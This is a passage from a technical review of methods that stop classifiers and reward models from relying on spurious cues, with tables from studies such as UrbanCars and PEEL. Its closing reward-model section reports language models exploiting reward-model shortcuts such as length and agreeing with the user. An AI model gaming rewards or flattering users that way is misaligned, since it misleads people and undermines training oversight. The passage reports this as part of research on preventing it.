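The partly forgetful model scored 45.5% without fine-tuning, so fine-tuning on ImageNet alone lowered its accuracy, with or without the adversary. When applied to the original CLIP, the adversary also gave lower accuracy than ordinary fine-tuning. Son and colleagues think that forcing the whole encoder to hide the domain makes it lose useful features from pretraining. Their method for making CLIP forget was itself a domain adversary, and its results give this explanation some support. They trained the encoder to make DomainNet images indistinguishable from random noise, and accuracy on DomainNet's sketches fell from 57.9% to 45.5%. Training on the captioned images without the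 adversary left it at 57.2%. However, ordinary domains have much more in common with each other than images have with noise.

The alternative leaves the domain information in the encoder. One output learns to describe an image's style, another predicts its class, and a penalty discourages correlation between the two. Training the encoder on style without this penalty raised accuracy only from 49.0% to 49.1%, so the improvement depends on separating style from class at the output.

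Fine-tuning can also undo the stability pretraining provides. In *Why Invariance is Not Enough for Biomedical Domain Generalization* (2026), a method that kept a medical foundation model's features frozen did better on every dataset than fine-tuning the same model. Ordinary fine-tuning optimizes accuracy on the training domains, and its loss doesn't require the features to stay stable on other domains.

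## Several cues at once, in classifiers and reward models

Most of the datasets so far contain one known cue, which the adversary has labels for, but real data often contain several. Suppose the bird photographs also carry a photo agency's watermark that agrees with the bird type 90% of the time. Suppose too that the watermark and the background are unrelated among birds of one type. An adversary with labels only for the background would not deal with the watermark properly, whichever form of independence it enforced.

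If the adversary also receives the bird type, the watermark gives it no further help in predicting the background, so the encoder can keep the watermark without penalty. Without the bird type, the adversary can use the watermark, which matches the background in 86% of photographs (0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10), so the penalty discourages the encoder from representing it. But the bird type matches the background in 95% of photographs, so the penalty discourages the encoder from representing the bird type even more. Rebalancing the backgrounds doesn't remove the watermark shortcut either, because the watermark still matches the bird type in 90% of photographs.

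### Removing one cue can shift weight to another

Khani and Liang prove in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* that removing one cue can make a model depend more on another. In their linear setting, many sets of weights fit the few training examples exactly, and training yields the set with the smallest sum of squared weights.

In their example, each input has three core features and the target is 2*z*₁ + 2*z*₂ + 2*z*₃. The model also receives two cues, *s*₁ = *z*₁ − 3*z*₂ and *s*₂ = *z*₁ − 3*z*₃. The only training example is *z* = (1, 0, 0), so both cues equal 1 and the target is 2. To fit it, the weights on *z*₁, *s*₁ and *s*₂ must add up to 2. Splitting that total equally gives the smallest sum of squares, so each weight is 2/3. Without *s*₂, the total is split between only two weights, so the weight on *s*₁ rises to 1.

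| Inputs available | Weight on *s*₁ | Error if only *z*₂ is 1 | Error if only *z*₃ is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core features and both cues | 2/3 | 4 | 4 |
| Core features and *s*₁ | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| Core features only | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Removing *s*₂ halves the error on inputs that vary in *z*₃ but raises it on inputs that vary in *z*₂. Removing both cues works best here, but removing every cue isn't always best. With a single cue equal to *z*₁ + 2*z*₂ − 2*z*₃, the model that uses the cue makes no error when only *z*₂ is 1, while the model without it is off by 2. Khani and Liang also show that balanced data doesn't guarantee that removing a cue will help, because the effect depends on how the core features vary in the training and test data.

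They then trained small neural networks on 1,000 celebrity photographs to predict whether someone was wearing lipstick. Besides the photograph, the network received a separate input for the cue, which was whether the person wore earrings. Removing that input changed accuracy as follows:

| Group | Share of photographs | With the earrings input | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 52.0% | 85.4% | 82.0% |
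| Earrings only | 3.4% | 33.3% | 59.1% |
| Lipstick only | 28.8% | 79.6% | 85.2% |
| Both | 15.8% | 95.0% | 84.1% |
| Everyone | 100% | 83.5% | 82.5% |

Overall accuracy fell by one point, but the average across the four groups, which estimates accuracy on a balanced test, rose from 73.3% to 77.6%. In another experiment, the network started with inputs for both hair colour and earrings. Removing the hair colour input lowered accuracy on the earrings-only group from 37.0% to 33.3%, a small change in the direction the theory predicts.

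Khani and Liang deleted an input and left the photograph unchanged, so damage to other features can't explain the losses. They did not test an adversary, which could also damage those features.

### Correcting for one cue out of two

In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) named the problem after the arcade game in which hitting one mole makes another pop up. Each picture in their dataset, UrbanCars, shows a car on a background with another object beside it. The label is whether the car is an urban type, such as a sedan, or a country type, such as a truck. The background (such as an alley or a forest road) and the object (such as a fire hydrant or a cow) each match the label in 95% of training pictures. The two cues are independent given the label, so both mislead in only 0.25% of training pictures.

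Li and colleagues tested Group DRO, a separate classifier for each attribute value, subsampling and last-layer retraining, but not an adversary that predicts the cue. The next table shows how these methods performed with labels only for the background. Its accuracies are calculated from the accuracy gaps they report.

| Training | Neither cue misleads | Only background misleads | Only object misleads | Both mislead |
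|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.4% | 83.2% | 86.5% | 29.3% |
| Group DRO | 97.8% | 91.8% | 69.1% | 39.5% |
| Separate classifiers | 96.1% | 96.9% | 67.7% | 69.5% |
| Subsampling | 94.5% | 93.9% | 56.2% | 56.8% |
| Last-layer retraining | 98.8% | 87.6% | 83.8% | 38.5% |

Every method reduced the harm from a misleading background and increased the harm from a misleading object. Li and colleagues measure reliance on the object as the drop in accuracy when only the object is misleading, and this drop grew by a factor of 1.2 to 3.2. With labels only for the object, the corresponding drop for the background grew by a factor of 1.2 to 3.9.

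These factors probably overstate the change in how much the models use the unlabelled cue, because they leave out the pictures in which both cues mislead, and all four methods improved accuracy on those. Averaged over both kinds of background, a misleading object lowered the ordinary network's accuracy by 33 points and that of the corrected networks by between 28 and 40. Separate classifiers reduced this drop and raised the average of the four columns from 75% to 83%. With labels for both cues, they did about equally well on every group, though their accuracy on familiar data fell to 89.0%.

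Methods that infer the cue from a network's early behaviour had a similar problem. After one pass through the data, an ordinary network's answers matched the background in 82.6% of validation pictures and the object in 60.6%, so its early mistakes mostly reveal the background cue. Learning from Failure, which uses such mistakes, reduced the background gap from 15.3 to 11.6 points, but the object gap rose from 11.2 to 18.4.

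Li and colleagues also found a cue in ImageNet that nobody had planted. Many of its training pictures of cartons carry a watermark in Chinese, and adding a similar watermark to every test picture lowered a standard network's accuracy from 76.1% to 49.4%. Training on pictures with altered textures made a network rely less on texture, but the watermark then raised its accuracy on cartons by 36 points instead of 30. ImageNet has only 50 test pictures of cartons, so that difference is three pictures, and the UrbanCars results are much stronger evidence.

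### How a group can get worse without more reliance on the other cue

*Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) gives a simple rule for when this happens. In a linear model where the features are independent given the label, logistic regression with unlimited data gives each feature a vote equal to its log odds of being right. A cue that is right 95% of the time gets a vote of log(0.95/0.05) = 2.94, and one that is right 90% of the time gets 2.20. Suppose the bird's own features indicate the right type 85% of the time, which gives them 1.73. The model classifies a photograph correctly if the votes for the right answer outweigh the votes against it.

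Editing the training photographs so that the background is random reduces its vote to zero. The table shows the total for photographs in which the bird's own features are right:

| Photograph | Before editing | After randomising the background |
|---|---|---|
| Neither cue misleads | 6.88 | 3.93 |
| Only background misleads | 0.99 | 3.93 |
| Only watermark misleads | 2.48 | −0.46 |
| Both mislead | −3.41 | −0.46 |

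The model now misclassifies photographs with a misleading watermark, even though the watermark's contribution to the output hasn't changed. Before the edit, the bird and the background together outweighed the watermark. In the regression example, by contrast, the weight on the remaining cue increased because the training data didn't determine the weights. The averages calculated from UrbanCars suggest that losing a cue that supported the correct class explains much of the result there too.

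Alavi proves that in this model worst-group accuracy never falls as more cues become random, even when accuracy drops for some individual groups. Randomising every cue isn't necessary, as long as the core features can outvote all the remaining cues together.

Alavi tested the rule on real bird photographs with both cues, using exact edits. Worst-group accuracy was 66.5% with ordinary training, 93.4% with random backgrounds, 85.8% with random watermarks and 98.2% with both. Randomising the background lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on photographs where only the watermark was misleading. A harder test planted eight cues in cat and dog pictures. Randomising four of the cues lowered accuracy by 42 points on groups where only the other cues were misleading.

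### Hidden cues in text

In *When and Why Does Bias Mitigation Work?*, Ravichander, Stacey and Rei (2023) planted two cues in six text tasks, three using lists of numbers and three using sentences, and corrected BERT for only one cue. This known cue was a particular word or number, and the hidden cue was an overlap between the two halves of the input. They tested reweighting, product of experts and confidence regularisation, which trains the model to be less certain on examples with the known cue. They mention adversarial training only as related work.

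The next table gives the results for product of experts. The cue columns show how often the model's answer followed the cue, so 50% means the cue had no effect. Accuracy is measured on test examples with neither cue. Each pair of figures compares ordinary training with the corrected model.

| Task | Known cue | Hidden cue | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which list starts with the larger number? | 98.6%, 50.2% | 53.4%, 60.3% | 94.5%, 94.0% |
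| Which list has the larger sum? | 97.8%, 49.9% | 60.6%, 62.7% | 83.0%, 80.8% |
| Is either sum divisible by 7, 11 or 13? | 97.9%, 50.2% | 68.7%, 99.2% | 49.9%, 50.0% |
| Synonyms or antonyms? | 90.2%, 49.5% | 75.0%, 100% | 67.6%, 70.1% |
| Logical statements with "and" and "or" | 84.7%, 49.5% | 63.7%, 74.6% | 100%, 93.8% |
| What does the pronoun refer to? | 92.4%, 47.7% | 72.7%, 100% | 50.2%, 50.6% |

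Product of experts almost eliminated the model's reliance on the known cue, but the model followed the hidden cue more often in every task. This shift was largest on the tasks where the model performed worst. On the divisibility and pronoun tasks, where accuracy stayed at chance, it almost always followed the hidden cue.

Ravichander and colleagues conclude that correcting for one cue consistently increases reliance on the other, hidden cue. This is true of reweighting and product of experts, but with confidence regularisation the model followed the hidden cue less often in three of the six tasks. When they left out the hidden cue, accuracy on the divisibility and pronoun tasks still stayed near 50%, because the model couldn't learn the intended task even without shortcuts.

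### Choosing the relevant cues from many labels

Medical datasets often have many labels that could mark a shortcut, and correcting for all of them is impractical. Twelve yes-or-no attributes and a yes-or-no diagnosis make 8,192 groups, most of them probably empty. *Causally motivated multi-shortcut identification & removal* (Zheng and Makar, 2022) uses two statistical tests to find the attributes that matter. An attribute must be related to the diagnosis given the other attributes, and the image must contain information about it given the diagnosis and the other attributes. High sugar intake, for example, can cause diabetic eye disease, but it probably has no separate effect on how the retina looks, so a model can't use it as a shortcut.

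Independence tests on whole images are unreliable, so Zheng and Makar first train a network to predict all the attributes, then run the tests on its predictions. They then train without an adversary, reweighting the data and adding a marginal penalty as Makar, Packer and colleagues do, but with HSIC instead of MMD. They find the weights without counting groups by training a classifier to tell real pairings of label and selected attributes from shuffled ones.

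In their bird experiment, the two real cues were the background and black patches that imitated camera faults. Ten other attributes were related to the bird type but had no effect on the image. The method selected exactly the two real cues in all ten simulations, whereas testing the raw images did so in only one. When they reversed both correlations, the method also had the highest AUROC of those compared.

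In their second experiment, models graded diabetic eye disease from data with one artificial cue that was 90% predictive in training. When they inverted the correlation, their method's AUROC was 0.72, compared with 0.69 for ordinary training and 0.68 for weights alone. The standard error was 0.026, so this is weak evidence. The experiment also didn't test the selection step, because there was only one cue to select. The method can't select a cue that has no label.

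### An adversary without cue labels

Yin, Wang and Ling (2025), in *MABR*, use gradient reversal without cue labels. A small classifier at each layer of the encoder predicts, without seeing the right answer, whether the main model will answer an example correctly. If it confidently predicts success, they assume the example contains a simple cue. They mark these examples as biased, along with those the main model gets wrong. They then train an adversary at each layer to identify the marked examples, and train the encoder to make it fail.

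Hiding whether an example is easy could cover several unknown cues at once, but it isn't the same as hiding a shortcut, since an example can also be easy because it is clearly written.

They tested BERT on predicting sentiment from tweets, with race as the attribute, and occupation from biographies, with gender as the attribute. The true positive rate gap is the difference between groups in how often the model recognises a class, combined over the classes.

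| Task | Accuracy: ordinary | Accuracy: MABR | Gap: ordinary | Gap: MABR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 77.1% | 76.6% | 0.243 | 0.137 |
| Occupation | 86.9% | 85.7% | 0.135 | 0.101 |

The gap shrank with little loss of accuracy, and training didn't use race or gender labels. It isn't clear that the proposed mechanism explains this. On the sentiment task, the classifiers that predicted whether the main model would be right were at least 79% accurate before adversarial training and at least 76% accurate afterwards. The main model was right 77% of the time, so always predicting that it would be right would be about as accurate on similar data. Yin and colleagues measured only accuracy and fairness, not performance on data where a cue had changed.

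### Finding cues by editing images

Alavi's procedure, PEEL, edits pictures, for example by replacing the background or removing a watermark, and measures how much each edit changes the model's output. An edit that changes the output more than a harmless edit such as a horizontal flip does reveals a cue the model uses. After checking a sample to make sure the edits haven't changed the object itself, PEEL retrains the model on edited pictures and repeats the search. A second version derives candidate edits from captions of the pictures that are difficult for the model.

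| Training | Waterbirds | UrbanCars | CelebA hair colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.1% | 20.0% | 44.8% |
| Group DRO | 86.3% | 80.5% | 87.6% |
| Last-layer retraining | 92.2% | 86.9% | 89.9% |
| PEEL, exact edits | 94.0% | 94.1% | – |
| PEEL, generated edits | 80.0% | 72.0% | 42.8% |
| Adversary that proposes edits | 74.2% | 24.0% | 48.7% |

The figures are worst-group accuracies. PEEL with exact edits beat methods that use group labels. Exact edits were possible only because the researchers built these pictures from separate parts. Edits from an image generator worked much worse, often because they didn't change the cue. Only 14–43% of the accepted background edits changed the true background category.

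The adversary in the last row learns to edit pictures instead of predicting an attribute. It mostly failed because it painted over the object, and the automatic check still accepted 79–92% of those edits. Such errors hurt accuracy. With random backgrounds but the watermark still in place, swapping the bird in 5% of the training pictures, which made their labels wrong, lowered worst-group accuracy from 93.4% to 63.4%.

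### Reward models

A reward model scores a language model's answers. Developers usually train it on pairs of answers to the same prompt, each labeled with the one people preferred. If the scores are *r*₁ and *r*₂, the predicted probability that people prefer the first answer is the logistic function of *r*₁ − *r*₂. Developers then train the language model to produce answers with high scores.

People often prefer detailed answers, which tend to be long, so the reward model may learn to favour length itself. It can learn to favour formatting and agreement with the user in the same way. These are shortcuts, but the distribution shift is unusual because training the language model moves its answers towards whatever the reward model favours.

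#### A kernel penalty

*Beyond Reward Hacking* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) adds a maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) penalty to the reward model's loss instead of using an adversary. The penalty compares groups of answers with different values of the cue, such as different ranges of length. The marginal version compares all the answers across groups, while the conditional version compares preferred answers only with other preferred answers, and rejected answers only with other rejected ones.

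The test for agreement with the user used questions in which the user suggests the correct answer but expresses doubt. The preferred answer began "Yes, you are right." in 80% of training pairs, and the rejected answer began that way in the other 20%. After training against an ordinary reward model, the language model used the phrase consistently on 92.7% of test prompts. The marginal penalty reduced this to 62.6%, and the conditional penalty reduced it to 19.8%.

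The conditional penalty's advantage fits the theory, because the phrase usually accompanied the better answer, so a marginal penalty conflicts with accuracy. But the user's suggestion was correct in these prompts, so the test measures how often the model uses the phrase, not whether it agrees with users who are wrong.

An experiment with reviews comes closer to a test on shifted data. The language model classified reviews as positive or negative, and every positive review in its training data mentioned a particular concept, such as food. The table gives accuracy on reviews that don't mention the concept, averaged over three concepts for each dataset.

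| Reviews | Ordinary reward model | Marginal penalty | Conditional penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 69.0% | 97.2% | 98.1% |
| IMDB films | 74.4% | 87.9% | 60.6% |
| Amazon shoes | 59.5% | 58.3% | 84.2% |

Each penalty raised accuracy on two datasets and lowered it on the third, so it's unclear from these results which one to use. Something other than cue removal may have caused the Yelp gains, since accuracy rose just as much on reviews that do mention the concept, from 70.1% to 98.6% with the conditional penalty.

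#### A penalty that is close to an adversary

Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, penalise mutual information between the cue and the reward model's representation of both answers. A second network learns to predict the cue from this representation, in alternation with the reward model. The reward model then learns to reduce the difference between two averages: the log probability that this network gives to the pair's actual cue value, and the log probability that it gives to cue values from other pairs in the batch. (The printed loss has the opposite sign, which would increase the difference.)

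Gradient reversal also reduces the first average, so the method is close to adversarial training, but subtracting the second average changes the gradient. For a balanced yes-or-no cue, the difference between the averages is half the log odds that the predictor gives to the right value, so the gradient with respect to those log odds is the same size however confident the predictor is. This avoids the weak gradient that reversal gives when the cue is easiest to predict. However, training keeps lowering the log odds even after the predictor becomes uncertain, and the difference is a reliable upper bound on the information only if the predictor is accurate.

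Li, Cheng and colleagues write the penalty as marginal, but their algorithm always puts the preferred answer first. Every pair therefore has the same preference label, which makes the penalty closer to a conditional one in practice. They report better results than earlier methods for length, agreement with the user and formatting, and better scores on general benchmarks such as school mathematics. The general scores don't isolate what happens when one cue stops being informative.

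#### Several cues in the same reward model

Length also shows why making a reward model completely independent of a cue can be the wrong goal. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites evidence that part of the correlation between length and reward reflects useful information, and argues that correcting one bias redirects the language model's training towards others. The biases can also be closely linked. In one experiment the paper describes, training a language model to exploit either length or agreement with the user increased both.

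*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) tries to deal with several cues without an adversary. It intervenes after training, when the reward model is used. The method measures length, the number of paragraphs, word overlap, exclamation marks and bold text, so it still needs a list of cues.

In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) avoid having to list superficial features by asking a language model which qualities a good answer should have. They add training pairs that differ in one of these qualities, such as factual accuracy, so that the reward model learns to respond to it. They also add pairs that differ mainly in superficial ways and label them as ties. The reward model can then learn to ignore a superficial feature that nobody has named, as long as the answers in some tied pairs differ in that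 feature.
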